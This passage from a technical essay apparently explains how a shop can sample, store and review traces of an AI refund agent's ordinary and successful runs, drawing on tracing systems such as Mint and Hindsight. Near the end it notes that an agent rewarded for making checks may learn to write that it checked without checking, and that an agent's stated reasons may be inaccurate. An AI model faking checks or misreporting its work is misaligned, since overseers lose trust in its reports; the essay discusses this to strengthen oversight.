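A random sample seldom contains a good comparison for a particular failure. If the agent refunds the wrong item for a customer who bought two kettles, and such customers account for 1% of refunds, the ten random runs from that day probably won't include another such case. The shop also needs matched successes, successful runs on the same type of task.

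One way to collect them is to note the type of each failed run and keep the next two successes of that type. These will usually come from the same day or week, so the software and the agent's instructions will be much the same. With ten failures a day, the shop would keep 20 more traces a day. When the feature under study has little effect, two successes per failure give about two-thirds of the statistical information that an unlimited number would, and four give 80%, so keeping many more adds little.

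The type should include only facts that were true before the agent started, such as the kind of request, whether the order number matches the item, and how many orders the customer has. If the shop also matched runs by the agent's number of searches, the failures and successes it compared would have the same number of searches, so the shop couldn't tell whether searching matters.

Matched runs also need to be marked so they can be left out of the totals, because their chance of selection depends on how many runs of the same type failed that day and isn't recorded in any configuration file.

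*Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) makes a similar comparison on benchmark tasks. It runs a coding agent several times on each task and groups the traces by task. A second agent reads them and reports the root cause of failure or the pattern behind success. A third uses the reports to improve the harness, the software that surrounds the model. The shop sees each request only once, so it has to group its traces by type of request instead.

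Some developers already store successful runs on purpose. *TrajectoryDB* (2026), which presents a database for agent traces, lists training as one use for the traces. Developers select successful runs and train another model on them. But a collection of training examples usually leaves out the failures, so it has the same bias as a study that includes only surviving companies.

### Storing the pattern of every run

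A large service produces too many traces to keep them all in full, but it can keep some information about every run. Huang and colleagues built a system called Mint that does this, after finding that sampling had deleted more than a quarter of the traces analysts at Alibaba asked for.

Mint separates each span into a pattern, which many spans share, and parameters, which vary. For the kettle refund, the pattern might be "refund order <any number>, amount between 27 and 81", and the parameters would be the order number and the exact amount, £34. By default, the top of each numerical range is three times the bottom. Mint also treats the order of the spans as a pattern. It stores each pattern once and records which traces match it in a compact list called a Bloom filter. The list never misses a matching trace but occasionally includes one that doesn't match.

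This works because ordinary requests are repetitive. In one hour, an Alibaba service produced 146,985 traces with only 8 patterns. Mint briefly holds the parameters in memory and sends them to storage only for selected traces, such as those with an error, an unusually high value or a rare path. It keeps an approximate trace of all other runs.

In Huang and colleagues' tests on two applications, Mint cut storage to 2.7% and network traffic to 4.2%, while keeping full detail for the 5% of traces they had marked as abnormal. Ordinary 5% sampling needs about 5% of the storage and keeps nothing from the other runs. Alibaba had used Mint in production for more than two months when the paper appeared. When analysts there needed four-day-old requests that nobody had known to keep, approximate traces supported about 80% of the trace viewer's functions, which was enough for their analysis.

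The ordinary traces also helped explain failures. Huang and colleagues injected 56 faults into the test applications and ran three diagnosis programs on the stored traces. With the same amount of storage, the programs' first diagnosis was correct about 50% of the time with Mint and 25% with the other tracing systems. The programs compare faulty requests with normal ones, most of which the other systems had discarded.

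With Mint, the shop could count second lookups in every run instead of estimating them from a sample. But the approximate trace of the kettle run might not show that the first lookup returned curtains, because the item's name is a parameter.

The savings would probably be smaller for agents. Huang and colleagues tested Mint on web services, where the program fixes most of the steps in advance, but two agents given the same request may take different paths. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) reports that a typical run in its tests has between tens and a few hundred spans. Runs that long won't often match step for step. The conversation text is also nearly all parameter.

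### Removing spans instead of traces

Wu and colleagues also keep every trace, but their system, Autoscope, deletes some of the spans within traces. It analyses the program's source code to find steps that always occur together. If the code that makes a payment always writes a receipt, a span for either step shows that both happened. Autoscope keeps at least one span from each such group, preferring those with unusual durations, and can later rebuild the missing steps from the code. It estimates the durations of those steps from past runs.

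According to Wu and colleagues, Autoscope made traces 81.2% smaller on two open-source test applications while keeping 98.1% of the spans affected by faults. Autoscope uses the source code to choose which spans to keep. When the researchers chose spans without the code, diagnosis programs did worse than with any of the whole-trace samplers in the comparison.

This limits how much Autoscope could shrink an agent's trace. The language model chooses most of the steps, so no source code guarantees that a date check will follow an order lookup. Autoscope could shrink the payment service's part of the kettle trace, but not the agent's own steps, which are what someone studying success most wants to read.

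### Triggers for success

*The Benefit of Hindsight* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compares its tracing system, Hindsight, to a car's dashcam that saves the last hour of footage after a jolt. Each computer writes full trace data for every request into its own memory and sends it only after a trigger fires. A coordinating program then follows "breadcrumbs", notes about which computers the request visited, to collect all the pieces before newer data overwrites them.

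In a test with 93 services, Hindsight captured 99% to 100% of the requests that the researchers had marked as unusual, and reduced the system's capacity by less than 3.5%. An ordinary tail sampler captured nearly all of them at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71% in full at 2,000 and 28% at 3,000, because it had to send every trace over the network before deciding which to keep.

Hindsight includes triggers for exceptions, for values above a chosen percentile and for labels rarer than a chosen share. Zhang and colleagues designed it to catch problems, but nothing in the mechanism requires the trigger to be a problem. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) watches agents for signals such as repeated actions, which call for a closer look without stopping the run. The shop could watch for promising signals in the same way:

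- **Recovery from an error.** A tool call fails, or returns something that doesn't fit the request, and the run still reaches an accepted result.
- **An unusual route.** The run succeeds with a sequence of tools that appears in fewer than 5% of successful runs of its type.
- **An unexpected success.** The agent completes a type of task that it usually fails.
- **A useful question.** The agent asks the customer or a supervisor something, changes its plan after the answer, and succeeds.

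The kettle run would set off the first trigger, because the lookup returned curtains. It would narrowly miss the second, because 50 of the 990 refunds without an error, or slightly over 5%, involve another lookup.

Some of these triggers may fire too often. In the command-line study by Zhao and colleagues, agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so a recovery trigger would have kept most of those runs. Hindsight limits how many traces each trigger can collect. In one test, Zhang and colleagues added a faulty trigger that fired on half of all requests, and Hindsight still collected nearly all the traces for two rarer triggers. Once a limit applies, however, the chance of keeping a run is no longer known. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* defines no weight for traces that a sampler keeps without a probability, so the shop should mark these traces, like the matched successes,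 and leave them out of the totals.

Hindsight can also save a chosen number of recent requests along with the one that set off the trigger. Zhang and colleagues used this to find which earlier requests had blocked a queue. The shop could use it to keep, say, the three refunds before each recovery, so that a reader could see how the agent handled refunds when nothing went wrong.

The main constraint is how long data stays in memory. By default, Hindsight reserves a gigabyte on each computer, which Zhang and colleagues expect to last about a minute. A busy service whose agent waits ten minutes for a supervisor could lose the start of the run before it ends. The shop has far less traffic, so at 2.7 megabytes a run and 1,000 runs a day, a gigabyte would last for most of a working day. But a customer who received a refund for the wrong kettle may not complain for a week, which would be too late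 to trigger saving the run's data.

The shop would keep about 50 traces a day: 10 random runs, 10 errors, 20 matched successes and up to 10 runs from success triggers. These would take up about 4 gigabytes a month. For a business this small, the simplest method is to hold every trace for a few days, select the 50 and delete the rest. A larger operator could move the unselected traces to cheap storage for a while, as OpenTelemetry suggests for data that might be wanted "just in case".

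### What each record should contain

Agent traces already contain much of the sequence of events. *When Agentic Executions Fail* uses Langfuse to record what a trace needs for diagnosis: model calls, tool calls, which agent acted, how agents passed work to one another, and the results of guardrails (automatic checks that can block an action), all with times and statuses. Someone studying success also needs to know how hard the task was, what the agent adjusted to, and whether the result turned out to be right.

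The table shows a record for the kettle run, with labels in place of the order numbers.

| Field | Safety-II question | Kettle run |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | How common is work like this? | Random sample; probability 1%; weight 100 |
| Task and difficulty | What kinds of work go right, and how hard are they? | Refund for one damaged item; customer gave the wrong order number and has one kettle order |
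| Working conditions | What varied around the agent? | Order search and payment service normal; agent version 14; 11 seconds |
| Plan changes | How did the agent adjust when its instructions didn't fit? | Order A was for curtains, so it searched by email address and found order B |
| Retries and recoveries | How did the run get back on course? | No failed calls; one wrong order, corrected at the next step |
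| Checks made | What did the agent look out for before it acted? | Item matched the complaint; purchase within 30 days; no check for a second kettle order |
| Human corrections | How much of the success came from people? | None |
| Outcome at the time | Did it go right, and by what test? | "OK"; the payment service accepted £34 |
| Outcome after 30 days | Did it stay right? | Payment record shows £34 received; customer didn't write again; a reviewer confirmed the item |

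The missing check did no harm in this run, but it is one of the most useful entries because it explains the later refund for the wrong kettle. Software can't record every check an agent doesn't make, so the shop would need a short list of important checks and a record of whether the agent made each one. The list could include checks that guard against the hazards Leveson would look for.

The software should record the task's difficulty before the run starts, using facts such as the number of orders the customer has. A person who judges difficulty afterwards will tend to rate failed tasks as hard and successful ones as easy. The recorded conditions should include anything that might explain a change in the agent's work, such as a slow payment service, a new model or revised instructions.

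When an agent changes its plan, the record should show what the agent saw and what it did next. The agent's written reason is also worth keeping, but it might not be accurate, so what the agent saw and did is better evidence.

The record should include people's approvals, edits and interruptions, and their answers to the agent's questions. Otherwise, if a supervisor changed a refund from £43 to £34, a researcher would wrongly credit the agent with getting the amount right.

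Most of these fields don't need a new kind of logging. *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* represents each run as an ordered list of events, each with a run ID, a time, an event type, the agent's role and the details. Its programs calculate live warnings and later statistics from this list. If the shop stores events this way, it can count recoveries afterwards and recount them if somebody thinks of a better definition of recovery, which it couldn't do from totals alone.

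The shop should record the outcome twice because the first entry is often wrong. The second entry should come from a later check that uses evidence the agent didn't produce, such as the payment service's records, further messages from the customer, and a person's comparison of the complaint with the item refunded. The shop should keep both entries so that it can measure how often runs marked "OK" had failed, and whether this happened more often for some types of task.

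This requires keeping the trace until after the outcome is checked. LangSmith keeps traces for 14 days by default, so the kettle trace would be deleted about two weeks before anyone confirmed the outcome. Keeping the selected traces for 90 days would leave time for the later check and for somebody to read them.

### A review that no alert starts

An alert gives people a reason to open a trace, but ordinary runs don't trigger alerts, so time to read them has to be scheduled regularly. Two people at the shop could meet for an hour every Monday, whatever happened the week before, and read ten runs from the random sample.

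Reviewers should first read each run with the outcome hidden, so that it doesn't bias their judgement, and note what the agent adjusted to, what it checked and what it might have missed. They should make their notes separately and then compare them. Like the observers at American Airlines, they will need written definitions with examples.

Once a month, the reviewers could also read the matched successes alongside the failures, as well as the runs that fired a success trigger. They should end each meeting by deciding whether to add the email search to the agent's instructions, require a check for a second kettle, start counting something new, or change nothing. Regular reviews would also put counters such as the number of email searches to use, so an engineer would be less likely to delete them.

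Ten runs a week is only 520 a year, so a language model will have to read most of the others. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes agents that test an idea against a whole collection of traces. One starts with simple statistics for every trace, then examines 50 to 100 more closely, and repeats its comparisons two or three times with different samples. It must support its conclusion with at least eight to ten pieces of evidence, each with a word-for-word quotation from a trace, so a person can check the work more easily.

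Its instructions forbid general conclusions from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison and describe confidence as high when there are more than 100. These limits don't account for how the traces were chosen. Even a random sample of 100 would establish a share of 10% only to within about 6 points. An estimate from 100 traces in a store full of errors could be badly wrong, so the shop should also give the model the sampling weights.

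### Which parts exist already

Companies already use several parts of this design, while other parts have only been tested or proposed. In the table, "proposal" marks a part that none of the systems or studies described here includes.

| Part | Status |
|---|---|
| Random sample alongside rules for errors | In use; Meyer and Cai recommend it |
| Weights stored with traces | In use at Elastic; off by default in OpenTelemetry's tail sampler |
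| More frequent sampling of uncommon work | Available in Honeycomb's software; in development at OpenTelemetry |
| Matched successes | Same-task comparison tested on benchmarks; matching live requests by type is a proposal |
| Mint | Used at Alibaba for web services; use with agents is a proposal |
| Autoscope | Tested on two open-source applications |
| Hindsight | Tested on benchmarks and a file system |
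| Success-side triggers | Proposal |
| Steps, times, errors and guardrail decisions | In use |
| Difficulty, plan changes, missed checks and later outcome as standard fields | Proposal |
| Model-assisted reading of many traces | Described in research |
| Regular review of ordinary agent runs | Proposal; American Airlines does something similar with flights |

The formats are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Adaptive Tail Sampling Processor* lists the sampler that Honeycomb is donating as "development", a stage before alpha. The rules for storing weights have the same status. A team that starts now should keep its own copy of each run's sampling probability in an ordinary attribute, so that changes to the standard can't make old records unreadable.

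### How the design could fail

The sampler could lose the runs that matter most. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler has one counter for traces it dropped because they were too large and another for traces it dropped before the waiting time was over. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) says that a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, and that an agent processing a loan application might make hundreds of calls to other software. If the sampler drops the largest traces, the random sample will lack the longest and probably hardest successes, but the weights will still be 100. The shop should watch both counters and treat any increase as a gap in the record.

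Successful runs could also become less informative if developers train the agent on them. The agent would repeat the methods that earlier reviewers had liked, and the next sample would make those methods look more common and better established than they were. Recording which runs were used for training would at least let an analyst compare the agent before and after that training.

A greater danger is that the measurements become targets. If the shop reports the number of recoveries per hundred runs, somebody will eventually want it to rise. But an agent has to make a mistake, such as opening the wrong order, before it can recover, so an agent that finds the right order immediately adds nothing to the count. If developers reward the agent for making checks, it may learn to write "the item matches the complaint" without comparing the two.

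The shop can reduce this danger by keeping counts of recoveries and checks out of staff bonuses and the agent's training rewards. It could judge the agent mainly by the later outcome, which is harder to fake. A manager who has to reduce complaints within 30 days could still make the complaint form harder to find, but a person who compares a random sample of refunds with the original messages would catch the wrong kettles.

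The weekly review is also easy to cancel, especially during an outage, when the people who know the agent best are busy with the outage and reading ten ordinary refunds seems less urgent. If the shop skips those weeks altogether, it will see ordinary work only from quiet periods and miss the refunds the agent completed while the payment service was failing. If traces are stored for 90 days, the reviewers can read that week's ten runs later.
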